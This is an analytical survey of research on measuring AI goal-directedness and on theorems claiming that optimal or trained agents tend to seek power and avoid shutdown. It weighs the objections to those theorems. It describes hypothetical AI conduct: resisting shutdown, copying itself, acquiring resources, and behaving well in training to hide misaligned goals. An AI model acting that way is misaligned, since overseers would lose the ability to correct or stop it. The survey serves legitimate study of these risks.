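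Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, had already turned a similar idea into a calculation. They start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's *intentional stance*, which means predicting something by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires. They define a *device* as a rule that maps inputs to outputs, and an *agent* as a goal together with the actions that would achieve it, allowing for some mistakes. An observer weights each hypothesis by its initial probability and by how well it predicts the system's behaviour, then adds up the weights separately for devices (*M*<sub>d</sub>) and agents (*M*<sub>g</sub>). If both kinds are equally likely at the start, the probability that the system is an agent is *M*<sub>g</sub> / (*M*<sub>g</sub> + *M*<sub>d</sub>).

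In the most general version, a description that is ℓ bits long gets the weight 2<sup>−ℓ</sup>. "If it's too cold, start heating" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally long, so if they predict equally well, the probability that a thermostat is an agent is about one half. Orseau and colleagues describe it as "on the knife edge". Their game-playing example is the AlphaGo network that proposes moves in Go. Its device description is a huge list of numbers, while "it wants to win" is very short. If the goal predicts its moves as well as the device description and is just 30 bits shorter, the odds are about a billion to one that it is an agent. Shah's utility function for the twitching robot has to list every twitch, so it is no shorter than the device description and doesn't make the robot more likely to be an agent.

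The result depends heavily on the weights. A program that contains a general planner and a goal is also a device, so if the weights count only length, the agent description can be shorter than the device description by at most the length of the planner. Orseau and colleagues consider also penalizing devices for computing time, but agents' planning time would go unpenalized, and almost everything may then look like an agent. They suggest compensating with a smaller weight for goals, such as 2<sup>−2ℓ</sup> for a goal whose description has length ℓ. If both descriptions of the thermostat are 20 bits long and we ignore the tiny penalty for its computing time, this change alone reduces its probability of being an agent from one half to about one in a million.

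Their experiments used a triangle that an experimenter steered around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The possible goals were the balloons. The possible devices reacted to the square in front of them and their own last move, which allows about 10<sup>14</sup> different rules. Some paths fitted a device better and others fitted an agent better, and a triangle that occasionally changed its target still counted as an agent. Xu and Rivera (2024) note in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* that the tests went no further than small gridworlds. A test on real chess would need a way to calculate good moves for every goal on the list.

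### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) score how goal-directed a system is instead of classifying it as an agent or a device. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is how much a utility function helps us predict the system's decisions.

To calculate it, we choose the decisions to examine and a utility function *U*. We then imagine agents that pursue *U* with varying competence and are otherwise as random as possible. For a single decision, such an agent takes each action with a probability proportional to exp(β × expected *U*), where β measures competence. At β = 0 it acts at random, and as β grows it almost always takes the best action. MEG compares the best of these predictions with a random guess:

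MEG = max over β of the average of [log π<sub>β</sub>(action) − log(1 / number of actions)]

Here π<sub>β</sub>(action) is the probability that the imagined agent takes the action the real system took. For several decisions, we add up the terms.

In the paper's example, a mouse can go left or right and smells cheese on one side. If it goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best prediction also gives that direction a probability of 80%. That prediction's average log probability is −0.50, compared with −0.69 for a coin toss, so MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two actions.

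If the room is always either too cold or too warm, a thermostat that always switches the heater correctly gets the same score per reading as the perfect mouse. Over 200 readings, it scores 139. A chess program with about 30 legal moves per turn can score at most log 30, or 3.4, per move, which comes to 136 over a 40-move game. It would score less in practice, since several moves are often equally good. MacDermott and colleagues interpret MEG as the amount of evidence that a system pursues a goal, and 200 correct responses are a lot of evidence. We therefore can't infer much from a high score about how clever or dangerous the system is. A chess program that always found the one move most likely to lose would also get the maximum score, because MEG is as high for behavior that predictably works against a goal as for behavior that predictably pursues it.

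"Measuring Goal-Directedness" tested MEG (maximum entropy goal-directedness) on a 4-by-10 grid with a cliff, a goal worth +10 and a wind that sometimes pushed the agent towards the edge. MEG fell towards zero as the agent's actions became more random. In another test, the goal grew from one square to as many as four, and MEG for the true reward fell because more policies did well by accident. But MEG stayed high when an algorithm searched for the utility function that best predicted the agent's behaviour. The agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a utility function that rewarded only those squares predicted it well.

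MacDermott and colleagues discuss the triviality problem, in which every deterministic policy gets the maximum score if utilities may depend on the system's own actions. They therefore let the user choose target variables that leave the actions out. If the target is where the twitching robot lies on the floor, and its jerks don't move it, it scores 0. If the target is the sequence of jerks, it scores 3 × 0.69, or 2.08. The user therefore has to make explicit the assumption that Shah exposed. Because a language model's actions are the text it produces, they warn that measuring its goal-directedness with respect to that text would not be very informative.

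### Can a measure be objective?

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that no such setting is neutral. A mouse that runs towards cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and we have to choose one of these descriptions before we can measure goal-directedness. They also consider a grid with two mice. If each mouse's best move depends on what it expects the other to do, a model of one agent in a passive environment no longer fits, and the calculation quickly becomes too large.

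Some of their examples are less damaging. In a grid without cheese, every mouse gets a MEG of 0, which is also the highest possible score there, so they say all behaviours are equally goal-directed towards cheese. If MEG measures evidence, 0 is the right answer, because we can't tell from a grid without cheese whether a mouse wants any.

Looking inside the system doesn't remove the difficulty. According to Rajcic and Søgaard, Xu and Rivera train classifiers to distinguish the internal states of networks trained with sparse feedback from those of networks trained with dense feedback, and treat sparse feedback as a sign of goal-directedness, but someone still has to decide that sparse feedback is the right label. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) questions whether behaviour can distinguish agents from non-agents even in principle. Its companion, *Formalising the intentional stance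 1* (2024), recommends studying thermostats "as if" they were agents, whether or not they lack something that real agents have.

An observer-dependent measure can still be useful for AI safety. Developers often know which outcome worries them, such as whether the operators keep administrator access to a server. They can test how well treating that outcome as the model's goal predicts its actions, without deciding whether the model is an agent in general. But they may overlook a relevant goal, and MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that this would make the score misleadingly low.

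### Preferences and errors in language models

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues looked for utility functions in language models. They showed the models pairs of written outcomes, asked which they preferred, and repeated each question with the order reversed. They then fitted a statistical model that gives each outcome an average utility plus some random variation. Larger, more capable language models gave answers that fitted this statistical model better and contained fewer cycles, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A.

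Shah's construction doesn't make this result trivial, because the same outcomes appear in many pairs and the answers could have been inconsistent. But because the model must pick one option, the test can't distinguish indifference from the preferential gaps described in the previous section. The test also measures only stated choices, and a model may consistently choose one outcome over another in its answers but do nothing to bring that outcome about.

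*The Hot Mess of AI* (2026), by Alexander Hägele and colleagues, separates errors that a model repeats from errors that vary between attempts at the same task. Suppose the correct answer is 10. A model that always answers 14 has a squared error of 16, all of it from bias. A model that answers 6 half the time and 14 the other half is right on average, so its squared error, also 16, comes entirely from variance. Hägele and colleagues define incoherence as the share of error that comes from variance, so it is 0 for the first model and 1 for the second.

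"The Hot Mess of AI" found that failures became more incoherent the longer models spent reasoning and acting. The effect of model size depended on the experiment, but in several settings larger models were more incoherent than smaller ones. The paper concludes that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

Variance can make up a larger share of a model's error even as the model becomes less erratic. If bias falls from 8 to 1 and variance falls from 4 to 2, incoherence doubles from one third to two thirds. Bias can also arise without a goal. A model that always gives the same wrong date for a battle is perfectly coherent by this measure, but it may just have learned the wrong date.

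## Power as the ability to achieve many goals

The usual reason to worry about an AI system whose goals are unknown is that most goals make the same things useful. Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, calls the resulting tendencies "drives", meaning that they will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. His opening example is a robot built to play chess. He argues that unless its designers take special precautions, it will resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself, and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. Bostrom (2012), in *The superintelligent will*, uses the name "instrumental convergence thesis" for the general claim that intelligent agents with many different final goals will pursue similar intermediate ones.

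The claim that agents seek power can't hold for every goal, because an agent whose only goal is to be off will not resist the off switch. The claim therefore has to be about most goals, which requires a measure over goals. It also needs a definition of power that doesn't refer to any particular goal. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) supplies both for agents in a Markov decision process. An earlier theorem had assumed that the agent's goals depend on resources, but the theorem in this paper starts from only states, actions and rewards.

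### The definition

Some philosophers hold that power is the ability to achieve a range of goals, and Turner and colleagues adopt this view. In their model a goal is a reward function *R*. The optimal value V\*<sub>R</sub>(s, γ) is the total discounted reward that an optimal policy collects from state *s* onwards, so it measures how well an agent in *s* can achieve *R*. They average this over a distribution *D* of reward functions, with two corrections:

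POWER<sub>D</sub>(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × average over R from D of [V\*<sub>R</sub>(s, γ) − R(s)]

The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent receives the reward for its current state whatever it does next, and power should reflect only its control over the future. The factor (1 − γ)/γ keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1. A reward of 1 at every later step adds up to γ/(1 − γ), which is 9 when γ is 0.9 and 99 when γ is 0.99. Multiplying by the factor turns each total into 1, so POWER is an average reward per step and we can compare it across discount rates.

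For example, suppose each state's reward is a separate random number between 0 and 1. An agent in a shutdown state can only stay there, so its POWER is 1/2, the average of one draw. An agent one step away from two end states can pick the better one, so its POWER is 2/3, the average of the higher of two draws. With three end states POWER is 3/4, and with *n* it is n/(n + 1).

One action seeks more power than another if it leads, on average, to states with more POWER. The definition of POWER assumes that the agent acts optimally, which sometimes gives strange results. For example, some policy picks the winning lottery ticket, so by this definition anyone who can buy a ticket has the power to win. Turner and colleagues note this and describe a variant that uses the best policy the agent knows instead of the optimal one.

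POWER also depends on the distribution *D*. If *D* contains only the goal of being shut down, no state has more POWER than the shutdown state. To claim that shutdown usually leaves an agent with less power, we have to compare POWER across many distributions, which the theorems do using the agent's options.

### Options that contain a copy of other options

With γ = 0.9, the discounted weights of the present step and all later ones add up to 10. A *visit distribution* shows how a policy divides this total among the states. The policy's value is the sum of each state's share multiplied by its reward. Two policies with the same visit distribution therefore have the same value for every reward function, so to compare the options at a state, we only need to consider the visit distributions available from it.

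A simplified version of an example in the paper has two rooms. The left room has two spots, A and B. An agent at A can stay or move to B, but from B it has to go straight back to A. The right room has spots C and D, and the agent can stay at either or move between them.

| Start | What the agent does | Discounted time in each spot |
|---|---|---|
| A | Stays at A | A: 10 |
| A | Alternates between A and B | A: 5.26, B: 4.74 |
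| C | Stays at C | C: 10 |
| C | Alternates between C and D | C: 5.26, D: 4.74 |
| C | Moves to D and stays there | C: 1, D: 9 |

If we swap the names A and C, and also B and D, the two options at A become the first two options at C. C therefore has a copy of A's options, plus one more.

Now suppose some reward function makes A the better place to start. It might give 1 to A and B and 0 to C and D, so that starting at A is worth 10 and starting at C is worth 0. If we swap the rewards in the same way as the names, starting at C is worth 10 and starting at A is worth 0. The swap always reverses the order when A was better. After the swap, an agent at C can earn at least as much as it could have earned at A before, because C has a copy of every option at A, and an agent at A can earn no more than it could have earned at C before.

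Every reward function that favours A therefore has a partner that favours C, but some that favour C have no partner that favours A. For example, if B and D have a reward of 1 and A and C have 0, starting at C is worth 9 and starting at A is worth 4.74. Swapping the rewards leaves them unchanged, so C is still better.

### How the theorem counts "most" goals

Turner and colleagues define the *orbit* of a reward function as all the ways of reassigning its rewards to different states. For instance, four different rewards can be assigned to four states in 24 ways. One state has more POWER than another for "most" reward functions if, in every orbit, at least as many assignments give the first state more POWER as give the second more. The pairing argument proves that C meets this condition relative to A. Distributions over reward functions have orbits too, so the theorem also covers uncertainty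 about the agent's goal.

"Most" here means at least half, rather than more than half, of the arrangements that favour one state over the other. If the larger set includes an extra option that is uniquely best for some reward function, as moving to D is, then more than half of those arrangements favour C in at least one orbit.

The vote gives every arrangement equal weight, although people may be more likely to specify some than others, as the paper acknowledges in a footnote. According to its later discussion, AI designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but it may still be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking.

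The same reasoning applies to actions. If one action opens up a set of options that contains a copy of what another action opens up, and the agent can't reach either set in any other way, the first action is optimal for most reward functions at every discount rate. Turner called the requirement delicate because the copy has to be exact. He gave an example in a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research. Before going shopping, you could phone a friend to ask for a lift or to say that you hate him and want him out of your life. After the friendly call you can still do everything that you could do after the insult, and you may also get a lift.

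### What the theorems prove about shutdown and resources

The condition is easier to meet for very patient agents. As γ approaches 1, only the agent's long-run average reward matters, so we can ignore the rewards along each route and compare the states or loops where the agent could stay forever.

Shutdown is a state that the agent can't leave. Turner and colleagues prove that if the agent could remain forever in some other state, then for most reward functions a patient optimal agent ends up somewhere other than shutdown. If there are two or more such states, it is false that for most reward functions the agent ends up in shutdown.

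This result applies to more than shutdown. It also implies that a robot will tend not to stay forever on one particular spot in the middle of a room, although it may often cross that spot. But a robot can't pass through shutdown on its way to somewhere else, so if it tends not to end up shut down, it must tend not to enter shutdown at all.

The paper proves much less about resources. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that optimal policies tend to accumulate them when γ is close to 1. The theorems do not represent resources or a second agent, and Turner and colleagues write that they do not yet formally understand when seeking POWER disempowers others. The formal work therefore supports Omohundro's claim about survival, but his claim about resources remains informal.

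Even where POWER is well defined, optimal agents don't always seek it. On AXRP, Turner imagined someone who can teleport anywhere on Earth except one place, and who could take an extra step to upgrade the teleporter to reach that place too. The upgrade increases their power but wastes time for almost every destination. In a small counterexample in the paper, one action leads to POWER of 3/4 and another to 2/3, yet with independent random rewards the action with higher POWER is optimal for only a third of goals. The result for patient agents avoids such cases if the agent faces a fork, where each action leads to outcomes that the other rules out.

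The theorems give no prediction when neither of two option sets contains a copy of the other, which is often the case. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) proves more generally that no notion of power that could count as a convergent instrumental goal ranks all the options an agent might face. It also argues that instrumental convergence is more useful for predicting behaviour if agents will have opportunities to gain absolute or nearly absolute power.

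### One shutdown state or ten

The theorem about shutdown compares one state with several others, so its result depends on what we count as one state. Suppose a factory robot will end up in one of four states: shut down, or doing one of three jobs forever. We draw each state's reward independently from the same continuous distribution, and the robot is so patient that only the final state matters. Each state is equally likely to have the highest reward, so the robot avoids shutdown in three cases out of four.

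Suppose a locked cupboard replaces the shutdown state. Inside, the robot can only choose which of ten colours a small lamp shows. It can keep any colour for as long as it likes or change to any other, but it can never get out. The model now has 13 possible end states, ten of them in the cupboard, so entering the cupboard is best in 10 cases out of 13, or 77%. The robot's POWER is 10/11 inside the cupboard, compared with 3/4 at a junction that leads to the three jobs.

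For the people in the factory, a robot in the cupboard is about as harmless as one that is shut down. An engineer who leaves the lamp out of the model has one state for the cupboard and finds that the cupboard is best in 1 case in 4, while a colleague who includes the lamp gets 10 in 13. If we instead distinguish a thousand versions of each job and keep a single shutdown state, shutdown is best in only 1 case in 3,001.

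The numbers change because drawing the rewards independently makes the colour of the lamp matter as much as which job the robot does. If all ten colours must have the same reward, there are again only four independent draws, and the cupboard is best in 1 case in 4.

Counting permutations has the same weakness. Suppose a reward function gives 1 to each of the ten cupboard states and 0 to the three jobs. Permuting its rewards among the 13 states produces 286 distinct reward functions, and only one of them gives every lamp colour the same reward. The other 285 reward some colours of a lamp in a locked cupboard but not others, and each counts as much as the first.

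This problem can arise in one of the paper's examples. In the video game Pac-Man, a player about to run into a ghost can die now or survive to reach thousands of other outcomes, so patient agents tend to avoid the ghost. This assumes that the "game over" state shows the final position on the board. Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, asked what would happen if every death led to an identical screen. Turner agreed that patient agents would then not necessarily prefer to stay alive, and that they would be a poor model of what we expect from smart agents. He suggested studying slightly less patient agents, which still care about the route to the final state.

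### The Dreamland problem

Thorstad bases an objection on the same feature. He replaces the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states in which the agent can step from any state to any other but can never leave the network. Only harmless things happen there, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of the options available everywhere else, so the theorem implies that most reward functions favour entering it.

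Someone who accepts this conclusion could easily solve the problem of agents that resist shutdown by giving them a Dreamland to go to. One might reply that a sophisticated agent would see that the states in Dreamland are all much alike and value them about equally. Thorstad has considerable sympathy for this reply, but points out that it gives up the argument from counting. If we can't use the number of states in Dreamland to predict whether agents will enter it, we also can't use the fact that shutdown is a single state to predict whether they will avoid it.

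A defender of the informal argument can accept the second half of the dilemma and say that a chess robot would avoid Dreamland because there is no chess there, however many kinds of sheep it could count. That seems right, but it assumes something about what the robot wants, and we could have used the same assumption to argue directly that the robot will avoid being turned off. The theorem was supposed to establish that conclusion without assuming what the agent wants.

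### An action log

In a forum discussion of the paper, one commenter found a way to make the effect disappear in any environment by adding to each state a log of the agent's past actions. The log affects nothing else, but it means that two different sequences of actions can never lead to the same state. The possible futures therefore form a tree that branches at the same rate everywhere, including after shutdown. If every state in this tree has an independent random reward, all branches have equal POWER, and no action is more likely than another to be optimal.

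Suppose an agent presses a red or a green button at each of three steps. Pressing red first shuts the agent down, and later presses do nothing. Pressing green first leads to one of four outcomes, depending on the next two presses. This gives five end states, and shutdown is best in one case in five. If a log keeps recording presses after shutdown, there are eight end states, and four of them follow a red first press, so shutdown is best in half of all cases.

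Turner replied that this changes the distribution of rewards. If we carry the original rewards over to the new model, the four logs that begin with red all get the same reward, because they describe the same physical situation. Shutdown is then best in 1 case in 5, as before. Drawing a fresh reward for each log instead produces goals that are almost all about particular sequences of button presses. These are like the utility functions over whole histories that Rohin Shah gave to his twitching robot, and Turner accepted that most goals of this kind give an agent no reason to avoid shutdown. He still expected agents to converge on power-seeking in practice, because the goals we might give them are much more structured.

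The commenter found it hard to believe that a harmless log could make a general claim about "most goals" false. But if the laws of physics are deterministic and reversible, a complete description of the world usually already contains a record of what the agent did, so the log is less artificial than it looks. The commenter proposed weighting each reward function by how likely we are to encounter an AI that pursues it, perhaps by giving more weight to goals with short descriptions. Turner wasn't sure this would help, because some goals about action logs also have short descriptions.

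The two of them agreed that instrumental convergence depends on which goals we consider likely. The argument about survival therefore depends on the premise that the goals AI systems will actually have mostly concern things that differ between running and being shut down, and mostly ignore differences that remain after shutdown. This premise is plausible for a robot that wants to win at chess, but the theorems assume a way of weighting goals and can't establish whether that weighting is right.

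Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* uses decision theory instead of this model, but it also studies agents with randomly selected desires. He finds that they are biased towards choices that leave less to chance and towards preserving their present desires. The second bias fits what Bostrom expected, but we would still need a reason to think that real AI systems' desires resemble a random selection.

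### A warning about citing the paper

The same commenter, who estimated spending more than 40 hours on the paper, later warned on the forum that nobody should cite it as a formal proof of a core alignment argument. The commenter counted about 19 non-trivial definitions but found no simple description of the environments to which the main claim applies. The paper seemed to address only one convergent goal, self-preservation. An early version had stated that farsighted agents will usually acquire resources, a claim that later became the conjecture.

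The commenter also doubted that the theorems cover many environments that involve chance. If a ghost in Pac-Man moves at random, a player who chooses to run into it right away can predict the final screen exactly, but a player who stays alive can't be certain of reaching any particular screen. The surviving player's options then contain no exact copy of the option of dying, so the theorem doesn't apply. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that irregular randomness can make their condition hard to satisfy, and hope that later work will extend the results to sets of options that almost match.

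Turner rejected most of the criticism but agreed with the advice about citing the paper. He thought the advice no longer needed repeating, because the paper includes a warning that its results do not prove that superintelligent agents will seek power. On AXRP, he said the paper by itself shouldn't significantly change anyone's view of real-world AI risk, since it concerns optimal policies and agents that can observe the whole state of their environment.

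## From optimal policies to trained agents

The power-seeking theorems are about optimal policies, while people who worry about AI are thinking of neural networks that a company has trained. In 2021 Turner and colleagues left the step from one to the other to future work. Anyone who takes that step relies on three bridge premises:

- *Near-optimality*: training produces a policy close to the best possible one for its reward function.
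- *Reward as goal*: the trained agent pursues the reward function its developers used, even in situations it never met in training.
- *Random draw*: the agent's goal is about as likely to be any one of the permutations in the theorem's count as any other.

There are good reasons to doubt that trained agents will be near-optimal. In reinforcement learning, an agent acts, receives rewards, and becomes more likely to repeat the actions that earned them. Some reinforcement learning algorithms provably reach an optimal policy eventually, but only under conditions that the real world doesn't meet. For example, Turner remarks that an AI that tried every action at least once would quickly kill itself.

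### What reward does during training

In the 2022 essay "Reward is not the optimization target", Turner argued against the premise that reward is the agent's goal. The essay is mainly about policy-gradient methods, which adjust a network's parameters directly after each rewarded action.

Suppose a robot can drop litter in a bin or on the floor, and a single parameter *w* sets the probability that it chooses the bin to 1/(1 + e<sup>−w</sup>). *w* starts at 0, so the probability is 50%. The robot tries the bin, and a person presses a button that gives it a reward of 1. The algorithm multiplies the reward by the slope of the log probability of that action, which is 0.5 here, and adds the result to *w*. The probability of choosing the bin rises to 62%. A reward of 2 would have raised it to 73%, and a reward of 0 would have left it at 50%.

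The reward determines how far the parameter moves, but the robot doesn't need a representation of the reward to choose an action. Training strengthens whatever computations led the robot to put the litter in the bin. Turner calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it reliably prefers getting reward to finishing the task when it can't do both. A robot trained to put litter in the bin could have an accurate model of the button and still have no tendency to press it.

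One objection is that training selects agents that obtain a lot of reward. Turner answers that training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If an agent gets its reward at a goal that is also the only red object, training selects equally for agents that seek reward, the goal, or red things.

The essay doesn't cover every kind of reinforcement learning. According to *When is reward ever the optimization target?*, the forum commenter gwern argued against Turner that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. Part of the disagreement is about words. *Two notions of a goal* distinguishes a state that an agent tries to bring about from a metric of success. The training algorithm clearly uses reward as a metric, but that doesn't settle whether the trained agent aims at it. Turner has also conceded that he overlooked how language models learn about reward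 from text before reinforcement learning begins, which means training could strengthen thoughts about reward from the start. He now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, but still doesn't expect ordinary training to produce it spontaneously.

In May 2023 Turner added a note to *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, his forum post explaining his theorems. He called the post correct in its narrow technical claims but "practically irrelevant to alignment". He thought its picture of reward functions was so unrealistic that it could harm readers' intuitions about alignment research. He has written elsewhere that the same mistake led him to misdirect thousands of hours into proving power-seeking theorems.

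This verdict may be too harsh. The mathematics is the same whether *R* is a function a developer wrote or a goal that emerged inside a network. If a trained agent plans towards some internal goal, we can let *R* stand for that goal and drop the premise that the agent pursues its training reward. But we then need a reason to think that training produces goals that resemble a random assignment of numbers to states.

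### Retargetability

The near-optimality premise is unnecessary. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) covers any procedure that takes parameters, such as a utility for each outcome, and returns a probability for each outcome.

Suppose a game of Pac-Man can end in three ways: a ghost kills the player, the player eats a cherry, or the player eats an apple. A decision procedure picks the outcome with the highest utility, and the utilities are 10 for the ghost, 5 for the cherry and 0 for the apple. The procedure picks the cherry if we swap the ghost's utility with the cherry's, and the apple if we instead swap it with the apple's. Of the six ways to assign the three numbers, four lead the procedure to pick a fruit.

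If the procedure instead always picks the outcome with the *lowest* utility, swapping utilities still changes the choice, and four of the six assignments again lead to fruit. Ignoring utilities and picking an outcome at random leads to survival two times in three. So an agent can tend to survive without being good at getting what it wants.

The general theorem concerns two sets of outcomes, A and B. A procedure is *retargetable* from A to B by *n* permutations if each permutation turns every setting that favours A into an allowed setting that favours B, and no two permutations ever produce the same new setting. Every orbit then contains at least *n* times as many settings that favour B as settings that favour A. The proof is by counting. If *k* settings in the orbit favour A, the permutations turn them into *nk* different settings that favour B.

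A learning algorithm can be too weak to be retargetable. Turner and Tadepalli discuss Montezuma's Revenge, an adventure game in which rewards are rare. DQN, a learning algorithm from 2015, can't train an agent to leave the first room, so no change to the rewards will send the agent elsewhere. With a better algorithm, an agent might stay in the first room because it contains a key and keys are worth more than swords. If we swapped the two values, the agent would leave to find a sword. Turner and Tadepalli's semi-formal analysis of such cases leads them to speculate that better algorithms are generally more retargetable, and that power-seeking tendencies will therefore become stronger as training methods improve.

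This strengthens the informal argument, which no longer needs agents to be nearly optimal but does need training to be retargetable over outcomes. Suppose an agent in Montezuma's Revenge has five possible first moves and will die unless it climbs down the ladder. If the parameters are rewards for final outcomes, most settings favour climbing down, because the agent can reach many more outcomes if it lives. If the parameters are rewards for the moves themselves, most settings favour one of the other four moves, all of which kill the agent. Turner and Tadepalli acknowledge that their results are less worrying for systems that are retargetable only over actions, though they think such systems are also less useful.

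The premise that reward functions are drawn at random also remains, even though developers choose them for a reason. What is true of most reward functions may not hold for the one a developer chooses. The count becomes relevant if developers have little control over which goals their rewards produce. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that different rewards would train different goals into an agent.

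### Counting only the goals that fit training

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, account for training by excluding goals that it would have ruled out. They assume that the agent learns a goal, represented as a reward function that may differ from the one used in training. Their *training-compatible goal set* contains every reward function for which the agent's actions in the states it visited during training are optimal. They then assume that training is equally likely to produce any goal in this set.

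When an agent was trained on the video game CoinRun, the coin was always at the end of the level, so the agent's behaviour fit both a goal of reaching the coin and a goal of reaching the end. When researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

In the theorem, an agent faces an unfamiliar situation where it can shut down or carry on. Suppose shutting down gives a one-time reward of 10, while carrying on lets the agent reach a state with a reward of 4 per step and stay there. With a discount rate γ, staying forever is worth 1/(1 − γ) times the reward per step. If γ is 0.5, staying is worth 8, so shutdown is better. If we swap the two rewards, staying is worth 20 and shutdown is worth 4.

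Swapping the rewards of shutdown and another state turns a goal that favours shutdown into one that favours carrying on, provided the discounted number of visits to the other state is greater than one. Under that condition, shutdown can be the best choice only if it has the larger reward, and the swap moves that reward to a state where the agent can collect it repeatedly. The new goal fits the training data as well as the old one because both states are unfamiliar. If there are *n* such states to which the agent can keep returning, each goal that favours shutdown has *n* partners that favour carrying on. At least *n*/(*n* + 1) of the goals therefore lead the agent to avoid shutdown, which is 90% if there are nine such states.

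Krakovna and Kramar list the assumptions they would like others to relax. One is that rewards are never negative. If every state including shutdown had a reward of −1, the agent would lose less by shutting down than by continuing. Another is that the agent can't reach any state it visited in training from the new situation. The theorem therefore doesn't cover a warehouse robot that moves to a new building and then returns to the old one.

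The proof also seems to need the assumption that the agent could not have reached the unfamiliar states during training. Suppose the robot could have left the warehouse at any time but never did. Swapping rewards among unfamiliar states could produce a goal that places an enormous reward outside. That goal would have made leaving optimal, so it doesn't fit the robot's behaviour.

A deeper problem is that training restricts only the rewards of familiar states, while the choice about shutdown depends entirely on unfamiliar ones. If their rewards are drawn uniformly, the agent's goal when it makes that choice is as arbitrary as in the 2021 theorem. But the CoinRun agent went to the end of the level, a simple goal that had worked before. If training had assigned random rewards to screens the agent had never seen, it should have headed for a random one. An agent's behavior in a new situation depends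 on the inductive bias of its training, which a uniform draw ignores.

A defender can drop the assumption that goals are drawn uniformly at random and instead make a prediction about learning. Staying in operation helps with almost everything that earns reward in training, so an agent might keep trying to stay in operation in new situations. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022), by Richard Ngo and colleagues, goes further, arguing that an agent with misaligned goals would behave well in training for as long as it expected supervisors to penalize bad behaviour. Its good behaviour would earn high reward, which would reinforce the misaligned goals behind it. This argument doesn't rely on counting goals, but it needs evidence that misaligned goals arise in the first place.

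### From useful to catastrophic

Even if a theorem about shutdown applied to real systems, it would not show that AI systems will take over the world. Thorstad distinguishes between what would help agents reach their goals (*goal realization*) and what they are likely to pursue (*goal pursuit*). A further claim, *catastrophic goal pursuit*, is that a wide range of intelligent agents are likely to pursue something, such as power, so far that success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

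Most people want some money, so goal pursuit is true of them. Very few want to rule the world, and Thorstad thinks this is partly because the idea doesn't appeal to them, not just because they expect to fail.

His charge of premise shifting applies here, because the theorems don't support catastrophic goal pursuit. A result about shutdown is a good answer to someone who says we could simply switch off an AI that was trying to take over, but that answer assumes the AI was trying to take over, which is the claim in dispute.

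One way to close the gap is to argue that an agent that wants to keep its options open will gather as many resources as it can and prevent humans from interfering. Thorstad, drawing on Gallow, responds that disempowering humans might close off options because it leaves fewer agents to interact with. He adds that an agent can value its options without valuing them enough to cause a catastrophe. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne likewise argue that a nation state that seeks power won't necessarily obliterate its competitors, since it may give some weight to the welfare of people who live elsewhere.

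The best reply to the charge is that the theorems were only ever one part of the case. Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) argues that systems that plan strategically in pursuit of problematic objectives will have incentives to seek power by default. This argument doesn't depend on what share of possible goals would give a system reason to seek power.

Thorstad answers that the objectives would have to be extremely problematic. An AI that cares slightly too much about whether people drink green tea is misaligned, but harmless. A catastrophe requires an agent that gives far too little weight to the harm of disempowering people, or values something else so highly that the harm hardly counts. He argues that no known example of an agent learning the wrong goal is nearly this extreme, and that many of the examples involve very simple systems. He also asked the language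 model GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, and it refused on moral grounds. This is weak evidence, because a model can answer a hypothetical question correctly and still act differently during a long task.

### Does it matter what other agents would want?

Thorstad's motivational inertness objection targets the random-draw premise. Suppose an agent values shutdown at 3 and every other state at 2 or less. Most permutations of these values produce an agent that avoids shutdown. But this agent acts on the values it has, which favour shutdown. The permutations are relevant only if it could easily have ended up with different values.

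He compares this to his own choice between helping an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, and robbing her, which he values at −100. Swapping the numbers would turn him into a robber. Adding blackmail and murder to his options means that most permutations of the values favour a crime, but it makes him hardly more likely to commit one. He expects something similar of a superintelligent agent with reasonable training data and a reasonable, though imperfect, capacity for moral learning.

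Thorstad's analogy to moral education works because we already know a good deal about how people turn out. We know much less about a new kind of system, so the count of possible goals that favor seeking power could serve as a rough starting point until we have better evidence. Christian Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* describes a cautious version of this argument. If most possible goals give an agent a reason to seek power, and it is hard to check which goals training has produced, then we shouldn't be extremely confident before deployment that a particular agent won't seek power. Thorstad's analogy doesn't refute this, because it assumes that the moral education has succeeded. But Tarsney is unsure whether reliable alignment will be difficult, and if it is easy, we will learn little from the count about the systems that companies build.

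### Agents with random desires

Gallow and Tarsney both use decision theory to find out what we could predict about an agent if we knew nothing about its goals. Gallow's agent, Sia, has randomly selected desires. Knowing how much Sia would like one possible world doesn't help us predict how much Sia would like any other.

A small example shows why such an agent tends to leave less to chance. Suppose Sia has ten actions. Nine each guarantee a different outcome, and the tenth is a coin toss between two further outcomes. We draw a utility for each of the 11 outcomes independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. The value of the coin toss is the average of two draws, which is less likely to be very high than a single draw. The coin toss is therefore the best action only 3.6% of the time, compared with 10.7% for each of the others.

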